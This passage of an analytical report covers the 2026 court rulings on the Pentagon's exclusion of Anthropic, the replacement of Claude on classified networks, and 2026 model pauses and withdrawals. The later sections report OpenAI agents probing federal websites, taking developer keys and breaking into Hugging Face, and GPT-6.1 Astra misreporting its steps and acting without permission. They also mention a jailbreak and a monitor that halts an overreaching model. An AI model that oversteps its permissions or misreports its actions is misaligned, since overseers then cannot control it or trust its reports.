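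Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The company had to show that its speech was protected, that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures, and that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In his February 27 post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memo, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

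The government answered that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. The February 24 meeting gives this some support. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei published his refusal, and offered to withdraw the threat if the company accepted the clause. But the press had already reported the dispute by then, and Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk before that coverage. She also pointed out that government lawyers later claimed Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed. Accepting the clause would not have removed that alleged danger.

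Michael's email of March 4 fits neither account well. If a new contract could have settled the dispute, officials can hardly have believed that Anthropic was likely to sabotage military systems. But the email suggests that they still cared about the contract term, as the government claimed. Lin concluded that they wanted to make a public example of the company and would then have quietly reached a deal.

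Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this leniency did not apply, because a customer does not order other companies to stop dealing with a supplier. She added that the measures would have failed even the more lenient test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

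Finally, Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by not giving it a chance to respond beforehand. Given that chance, the company could have corrected Michael's claim that it could switch Claude off during an operation. She found no emergency that justified skipping this step, since the Pentagon decides when to install any future model.

The government won on a few points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. Five agencies were also not held liable on one claim because they had taken only interim steps.

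Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that judges can review national security decisions. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Commanders do need to know in advance what a tool will do. That is a reason for the Pentagon to choose another tool, which Lin left it free to do, but it does not explain why agencies with no military role also had to stop using Claude.

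### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The case under the 2018 act went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

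At the argument on May 19, two of the three judges seemed to favor the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, calling the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

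The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25, in an opinion that Katsas wrote and Rao joined. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by its own staff or by contractors, was a risk under the 2018 act. It also rejected both constitutional claims, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI.

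The majority found that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and then letting it contest the decision. The 2018 act allows officials to delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and Hegseth had made that finding, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with the government wanting Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for six months, as the company argued in its first motion. Court records show that Anthropic received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration in early June, three months after the exclusion took effect.

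### Why the majority counted training as a risk

By the time of the ruling, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could reach a Claude Gov model already running on a military network. The majority therefore based its reasoning on how Anthropic makes its models. The company trains Claude to refuse some tasks and says so publicly. Katsas concluded that this training manipulates the product's design and function, in the ordinary sense of those words. Under this reading, the risk that Anthropic would manipulate Claude was a "certainty", because it already did so.

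Anthropic's motives did not change the result. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that the company acts "with noble intentions", according to RedState. The majority decided that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, and that the 2018 act concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever the reason. It could reach this conclusion without rejecting Lin's reading of the older statute, where the word "adversary" does imply hostility.

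To explain why training made Claude dangerous to the military in particular, the majority pointed to Claude's earlier refusals and to the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left officials unsure whether the model would work as they intended. In the central passage, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was able and prepared to back its contract terms with training, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defense system might "fail to engage".

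This passage explains why future versions mattered. A customer can break a contractual ban on autonomous weapons and argue about it in court later, but if the developer trains the same ban into its next model, the model may refuse a task, perhaps in the middle of an operation. An official who relies on Claude therefore has to consider both the current version and what Anthropic might train into the next one after another disagreement.

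The evidence for this fear is thin, though the fear is coherent. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial version of Claude, and the dispute over the operation was about a question an executive asked, not a refusal by Claude. Neither shows that Anthropic trained the military's version of Claude to enforce either of the company's two contractual limits. The majority asked only whether the Pentagon's prediction had enough support, so it did not have to find that Anthropic had done this or would do it. Judges seldom overrule such predictions in matters of national security.

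The reasoning is also hard to limit to Anthropic, because all leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. If such training is manipulation whatever its purpose, those models meet the definition too. A supplier's protection then depends on the act's other requirements, that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. Hegseth made both findings against Anthropic, and the majority accepted them.

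Officials can therefore put pressure on how models are trained, the decision developers otherwise control most. If the Pentagon asks for a model that refuses less and the developer says no, officials can now cite a ruling that treats trained refusals as a possible ground for exclusion. They still can't do the training themselves, but a company with a large defense business may decide that keeping a particular refusal is not worth the risk of being excluded.

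The act's definition also includes manipulation of a product's "retirement". Congress probably meant the disposal of old equipment, but after this ruling a government lawyer could argue that a developer manipulates a product by withdrawing a version the military depends on. Excluding the company would be an odd remedy, because it would not bring the old version back.

### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had read the 2018 act too broadly. In her view, Congress passed it to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

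Henderson relies on the purpose of the law, while the majority relies on its wording. The wording favors the majority, because "any person" is clearly broader than "adversary", and Congress could have reused the older term. But the list before "otherwise manipulate" consists mostly of hostile acts, and courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones. Henderson's reading also explains why Congress called the danger a "supply chain risk", which would be a strange name for a disagreement over contract terms that both sides knew about.

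The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the result troubling and warns of more uncertainty for contractors. Michael welcomed the ruling and, according to MeriTalk, wrote that it would keep private companies' opinions out of the chain of command.

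### Choosing, refusing and punishing a supplier

The two courts' readings of "supply chain risk" are compatible because the courts interpreted different statutes. Their constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. They differ partly because Lin also reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's boycott, while the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 act. The judges also disagreed about why officials acted. Lin found even the narrower designation of March 3 retaliatory, but the appeals court upheld an exclusion of the same date. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the exclusion's stated reasons also came largely from Michael's memo.

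Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to choose which AI models it uses. Lin wrote that it is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her March order had expressly allowed it to move to other developers. The majority accepted that officials may treat "all lawful uses" as an essential term. Neither ruling gives a developer a right to have the military use its model, and neither would stop officials from preferring a worse model whose maker accepts their terms.

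Refusing a supplier is more complicated when the military uses its products through other companies. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through platform partners, so declining to sign with Anthropic would not by itself have removed Claude from a contractor's product. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules could not deal with this. She replied that existing rules bar contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to a company that the government has debarred. But that rule excludes off-the-shelf products, and officials need grounds to debar a company. Officials could more simply specify in each contract which models the contractor may use, though they would have to do this for every system that includes Claude.

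The 2018 act is a much stronger tool because it applies directly to subcontractors. The exclusion remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observe, the government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of defense work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement.

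The rulings mainly affect how officials can punish a company for criticizing them. The California court's permanent injunction bars agencies from enforcing Trump's government-wide order or Hegseth's boycott, and the appeals court revived neither. Officials who want to punish a critic must at least keep the measure within defense procurement and give a reason other than the criticism. The appeals court majority accepted a company's refusal of a contract term as such a reason, and almost any dispute with a supplier involves a refusal of this kind.

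A refusal to do business with Anthropic may affect the company much as a punishment would. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The exclusion alone should cost less, because it doesn't cover civilian agencies or defense contractors' other business. But Anthropic could still lose more from it than from losing one contract, and other developers will know this when they negotiate with the Pentagon.

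### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider their ruling or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Full-court rehearings are rare. Courts usually grant them when a ruling conflicts with precedent or raises a question of exceptional importance, and Anthropic says this ruling does both. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in the petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

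The second argument has some support in precedent. On August 18 the same appeals court held in *Hesai* that the Pentagon should have notified a firm before labeling it a "Chinese military company", and Lin relied on that decision. But *Hesai* concerned a different list, and the 2018 act expressly allows later notice in urgent cases, so Anthropic would have to persuade the judges that the matter was not urgent.

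Thayer's institute filed a brief against a rehearing, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of the most advanced models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government opposed the petition on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a ruling whose reasoning could apply to every developer that trains its models to refuse requests.

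The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and they are little evidence of how often the court denied similar requests. A rehearing would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

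## Replacing Claude on classified networks

While the courts considered whether the exclusion was lawful, Pentagon staff had to remove Claude from systems they used every day. President Trump's order of February 27, 2026 gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to do so, MeriTalk reported. Hegseth gave Anthropic the same period to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Two weeks after the six months ended on August 27, about a tenth of the classified work had still not moved off Claude.

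### Claude in the war with Iran

Officials expected Claude to be hard to replace. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published 12 days before the order, quotes one who conceded that the other companies were "just behind" on specialized government applications. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quotes a senior official who predicted that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

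In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael says the Pentagon's leaders recognized after the January raid in Venezuela that they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". When he learned that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, he wondered what would happen if an outage or a refusal stopped the software during the next raid.

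The military still had no alternative to Claude when the president gave his order, so it kept using Claude during the war with Iran, where AI was helping troops identify potential targets quickly. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

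Officials could have blocked Claude in a day, as the Office of Personnel Management did, but they would have lost the tool during a war. The months that followed therefore reflect how long the Pentagon needed to find and install a substitute. There is no public evidence that Anthropic slowed the process, and Amodei had offered to help with the move before the talks collapsed.

Some of the resistance came from the government's own staff. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from three weeks after the order, describes people returning to Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude had been doing. Software developers were losing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the agents they had built to sift data. A Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to automate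 tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to slow-roll it, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline.

In Feaver's terms this is shirking by people who worked for the government, not the developer. Another official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", so the threat of punishment had some effect. The report relies on a few mostly anonymous sources, so it can't show how much of the delay was deliberate.

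### What a switch requires

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. According to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), it combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web, and its AI tools turn that data into recommendations. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. These figures come from the company that sells the system, but if they are roughly right, a headquarters that lost the tool could not easily return to the old method because it would no longer have enough staff.

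The Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir, according to Mathews (2026). Maven contained many prompts and workflows that programmers had built with Claude Code. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software (CNA, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). The Pentagon had wanted this integration, which made the models more useful but also harder to remove. In its 2025 announcement, CDAO said it was embedding commercial models in Maven and other data platforms so that staff could use them in their existing work.

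Before a model can replace Claude on a classified network, it needs its own security approval to run there. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor expected it to take months.

Programmers then have to connect the new model to the software around it. For example, a platform might pass a list of coordinates from the model to a mapping program, which may reject the list if the new model adds a sentence of explanation. Prompts also need rewriting, because wording that staff refined over months for one model may get worse answers from another.

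Small differences add up in a long workflow. If a new model gets each of ten steps right 98 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all ten right only 82 percent of the time (0.98^10). Testers therefore have to run complete tasks as well as single questions, preferably tasks whose right answers they already know. An update from the same developer also requires much of this testing, but usually no new contract or connection.

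Users also have to learn a new tool. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a specialist in automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, said she expected a slightly higher risk early in the transition because users would be checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its successor made different ones. The magazine expects the change to be hardest for the most skilled users, who had built the most customized workflows.

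### How much had moved by the deadline

On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the Pentagon was on track to finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Michael did not specify whether the 90 percent referred to systems, users or computing. The remaining work could have been a few minor programs or the hardest ones to convert.

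Michael did not date Maven's move either, but his remark and Stanley's allow a rough estimate. If the transition could not start before mid-April and ended at least two months before September 10, Palantir finished between about seven weeks and four and a half months after the president's order, much faster than Saunders estimated. Palantir already had an approved platform on the network, which probably saved time, and the work had the attention of the Pentagon's leaders. Officials may also have shortened the testing. They have not published which tests the new models went through or how the results compared with Claude's.

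| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | The president orders the removal |
| March 17 | 18 | Stanley says the move will take more than a month to start |
| May 25 | 87 | The press reports that military users are testing OpenAI and Google models |
| August 27 | 181 | The six-month phase-out ends |
| September 10 | 195 | Michael says about 90 percent has moved |
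| September 30 | 215 | Michael's target for the rest |
| October 11 | 226 | Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Claude |
| November 20 | 266 | Michael says the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities" |

It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon met the September 30 target. On October 11, Sankar told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He knows Palantir's systems well, but Michael had already counted those systems as finished, so Sankar's statement is weaker evidence about the remaining tenth. Palantir also had a commercial interest in describing the change as painless.

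A Pentagon spokesperson later said that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", but did not say when the last of them was removed. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* places the halt eight months after the designation, which would be around the start of November, though the spokesperson may have been confirming a halt that happened weeks earlier.

On October 26, however, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The two reports they link to for that struggle are from March, so the reports do not contradict what officials said in the fall. Their doubt about the replacement's quality is harder to dismiss, since the military could remove Claude from a system and leave it working less well than before.

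Michael's latest statement is narrower than the spokesperson's and leaves room for other uses. Asked on CNBC on November 20 whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", and not for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In May he had described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software flaws, as "a separate national security moment". He did not say in November whether the Pentagon had access to it.

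If the D.C. Circuit reheard the case and ruled for Anthropic, officials could readmit Claude but would not have to. If they did, staff would have to repeat much of the replacement work to switch back.

### Who chose the successors

The president decided which company to remove, but no public account describes an elected official choosing the replacements. Political appointees decided which companies could compete. Michael contacted OpenAI, helped bring xAI onto classified networks and sought to add Google. On the podcast where he described the "whoa moment", he said he wanted all of them on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy".

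By late May, experienced military AI users in five regional commands were testing models from OpenAI and Google. They worked on a platform separate from Maven, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), which presumably let them compare the models without disrupting live operations.

Palantir also had to connect the new models to its products. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that the products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably be integrated with other large language models", as Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) reports. By October, according to Sankar, the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The people building each application chose its model.

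Michael judged the result largely by users' preferences. He said in September that people working with Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them". In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts may be right, because developers had released several new versions between the two statements, and a fast model can still be inconsistent. But neither gave figures, and Michael had a strong interest in presenting the switch as a success.

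User preference is a sensible way to choose a model for drafting and searching, where people can see whether an answer helps them, but a poor way to choose one for targeting. An analyst may like a quick, fluent model without knowing how often it misidentifies a building, which only a test against known answers would show. Leaders who let users choose need such results to know when to make the choice themselves.

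### Compared with relieving an officer

When a superior relieves a commander, a deputy can usually take over the same day. The deputy already has the clearance, knows the plans and the staff, and has learned the same doctrine, the armed forces' common guidance on how to plan and fight. Subordinates can keep using the same procedures. A permanent successor in a senior post may wait months for Senate confirmation, as many nominees did during Senator Tuberville's hold in 2023, but someone is in command in the meantime.

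In February, the Pentagon had no second model cleared for classified work that could replace Claude. Having one could have avoided some of the delay, because the contract and the network approval would already have been in place. The Pentagon would still have had to rewrite and test the workflows because, unlike officers from different units, who learn a common doctrine, models from OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to be trained to respond to an instruction in the same way.

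Comparing Claude's removal to relieving one officer also understates the size of the change, because many commands used Claude at once. Removing it was more like dismissing everyone with a particular specialty. But once programmers have connected and tested a successor for a task, they can give it to every headquarters that does that task the same way, whereas a good deputy can replace only one officer.

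### Relying on several suppliers

Michael called the Pentagon's sole reliance on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He argued that troops would have been left with an inferior tool if that model had fallen behind its competitors, and added that the leading developer can change every month. The history of Maven supports his argument. Google was the main industry partner in Project Maven, the program behind the platform, until it withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the work. A customer with other suppliers loses less when one leaves or is dismissed.

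In a commentary for Federal News Network, Roslyn Layton of the consultancy Strand Consult argues that the ability to swap suppliers gives the Pentagon bargaining power it has lacked for decades, though she acknowledges that integration becomes harder. A backup model is ready only if staff have tested it on the same tasks as the main model and continue to test it. If an office has 50 workflows and its main model changes six times a year, testing every workflow after each change takes 300 tests a year. Adding one backup that changes as often raises the total to 600. An office that skips the backup's tests may still face a long delay when it needs to switch, even though it has a second contract.

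Even with several models inside Maven, the Pentagon is also just as dependent on Maven itself. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. Sankar says customers' ability to choose and switch models has been driving Palantir's commercial growth. The easier it becomes to replace a model within Maven, the less reason the Pentagon has to leave the platform, so Palantir may gain some of the bargaining power that developers lose.

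Having several suppliers makes it easier to remove a developer, but each company still decides when to replace versions of its models. If OpenAI withdrew the version of ChatGPT that Maven's users prefer, those users could move to Grok or OpenAI's next model, but staff would have to retest their workflows either way. Open-weight models such as Nemotron are the exception among the successors Sankar named, because the Pentagon can keep its own copy. That copy is a useful fallback only if the model is good enough for the work and staff have tested it beforehand.

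## Models that developers paused, withheld or retired in 2026

Having several suppliers helps the Pentagon only if at least one of them offers the version it wants. During 2026 developers restricted access to their strongest models, paused work on some, cancelled the release of one and withdrew an older one from some products. A military customer can object to these decisions or buy from someone else, but it can't release a developer's model itself. The companies did not make all of these decisions freely. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another.

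### Access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected researchers and organizations early access to Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws, but did not offer the model to the public. According to Small Wars Journal, the company was concerned that attackers could use the same ability as a weapon. Axios reported that more than 40 organizations had access by late April. The program later grew to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

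The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was one of the first users of Mythos. A source told Axios that other parts of the Pentagon were using it as well. Only weeks earlier, Hegseth, who has authority over the NSA, had designated Anthropic, the model's developer, a supply chain risk. Small Wars Journal calls the arrangement "legally murky" and notes that nobody has confirmed whether the NSA uses Mythos in offensive operations. Most other organizations with access used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

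The government's attitude to Anthropic softened around this time. In late April President Trump said the company was "shaping up", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Anthropic did not use its control over Mythos to keep the model from the military, even though it was suing the Pentagon.

Anthropic also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks. A Commerce Department center reportedly tested Mythos, but CISA was not on the list of organizations with access in April. An intelligence agency in the Pentagon had the model before CISA, the main civilian agency for cyber defense. Axios did not establish why CISA lacked access, but staff cuts and turmoil at the agency may have slowed its efforts to get the model.

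In the same month, OpenAI restricted access to a cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It showed the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders at an event in Washington, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI vetted government applicants in the same way as commercial customers, whereas in ordinary defense procurement only the government vets the supplier, as it had vetted Anthropic.

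### Who caused the suspension of Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which gave the public many of Mythos's abilities. It limited a related model, Mythos 5, to a smaller group. Three days later, it switched off both models for every customer.

Anthropic suspended the models because of a US government order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had received an export control directive at 5:21 that afternoon. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Although it did not bar Americans, Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not check all its users' nationalities within hours.

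The directive did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

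Outsiders can't tell how serious the risk was, because the government did not publish its evidence and Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. But officials had a chance to examine the model. Anthropic said that in the weeks before the launch it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. Taking part in those tests did not commit the government to accepting the release.

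A government order meant to keep Mythos 5 from foreigners also cut off some users in the US military. Defense One reported that some NSA analysts received notice that they could no longer use the model. According to a US official cited by *The Economist*'s defense editor, the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, lost access because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing. A second source told Defense One that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements.

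The Commerce Department began to relax the restrictions on June 26, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter allowing it to restore Mythos 5 to about 100 approved government agencies and companies, according to Capacity (2026). The published reports do not say whether the NSA was one of them. Axios reported the next day that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve the return of Fable 5 to ordinary customers. The military was removing Anthropic's products from its own networks at the time.

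The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more closely with the government.

A milder example came in June, when OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI told officials who the partners were but did not name them publicly, so it is unclear whether any were defense users. It said it did not want such a process to become the norm, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The government had formally made a request, not an order, but OpenAI received it within two weeks of the Fable directive and had good reason to take it seriously.

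Both companies object to the government deciding case by case. They want the administration to turn the voluntary reviews that Trump set up by executive order on June 2 into a regular process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out how.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

By September OpenAI had imposed restrictions of its own, delaying parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). It had concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given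 only a general goal.

OpenAI's testers had seen Astra do something similar. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them so that opening a single file let the attacker run commands on the computer. It also found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of an operating system. OpenAI reported these results itself, but it had little to gain from exaggerating a danger that delayed its product.

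The company responded by offering two versions of Astra. Most customers got one that refuses much more. In tests where people tried to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would also interfere with some legitimate defensive work. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a program for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports the restriction.

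An OpenAI spokesperson said that the testers with full access to Astra included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI declined to name the organizations, so the public doesn't know whether the Pentagon or the NSA was among them. Access for one agency also doesn't imply access for another. For example, an NSA team might be able to use Astra to look for flaws in a weapons system while a Navy cyber unit using the standard version gets a refusal.

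OpenAI also added a monitor that could matter more to ordinary military users. It checks Astra's reasoning and actions and stops the model if it seems to be exceeding its instructions. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action and continue. When other software is using the model through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), the task just stops. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitor would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. An agent reconciling supply records overnight could stop halfway, with nobody there to restart it. It is not publicly known whether the monitor runs on OpenAI's models for the Pentagon.

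In explaining the delay, OpenAI described its own tests and rules and did not mention a Pentagon request for one. In February, OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil because the people defending the country should have "the best tools available", but by September it was deciding which of them could use the best version of Astra.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had done things on federal websites that nobody had asked them to. Hours later it paused training its latest models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). At the Department of Education, the agents had found developer keys, which software uses to request data. In another case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere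 online. Both agencies said they had found no harm or leak of private data. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI as saying that its September pause covered evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as well as training. Inference means running a trained model, and tools let the model do things such as search the web or run code. If the pause had covered customers' use, it could have disabled military agents built on those models, because an agent without tools can suggest an action but not take it. OpenAI more likely meant its own research, since it listed tool use alongside training and evaluation.

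OpenAI warned the federal agencies whose sites its agents had visited. The Los Angeles Times report does not mention consultation with the Pentagon or any exemption for defense users. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. When reporters asked Trump about AI that weekend, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He was talking about the industry in general, but the pause went against the stated preference of the only elected official in the military chain of command.

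Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports. The model also sometimes continued a task without permission and used outside tools even when this could be dangerous, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian report on the same interview. According to the same report, OpenAI said the training pause had not affected this model.

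GPT-6.1 Astra performed better than its predecessors on complex tasks without human help and was less inclined to avoid work, according to 24 Chasa and Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. A customer with only a few weeks for testing could miss false reports from such a capable model. For example, a logistics officer might ask the model to check 400 maintenance records, and it might check 350 but report that it had checked them all. A tester who looked only at the finished summary might rate it above a model that accurately reported stopping early. The tester would have to compare the report with a log of the model's actions to notice the problem.

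No public account describes OpenAI asking the Pentagon about the cancellation or offering it the model separately. OpenAI planned to build later models on the same base, and the wait for a replacement was fairly short. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, between 17 and 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. For most military work, a delay of that length does less harm than an agent that misreports what it has done.

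### Retiring GPT-5.5

Retiring a model affects work that people already do with it. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from some of its products in 2026 but kept it available through its API. People who chat with a model can usually move to the next one easily, but a company that has built software on the API faces some of the same rewriting and retesting that Palantir faced with Maven when it switches models.

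OpenAI had the usual economic reason to move people off the model, since newer models use its computers more efficiently. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, it said that Terra, the middle model in the series, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price.

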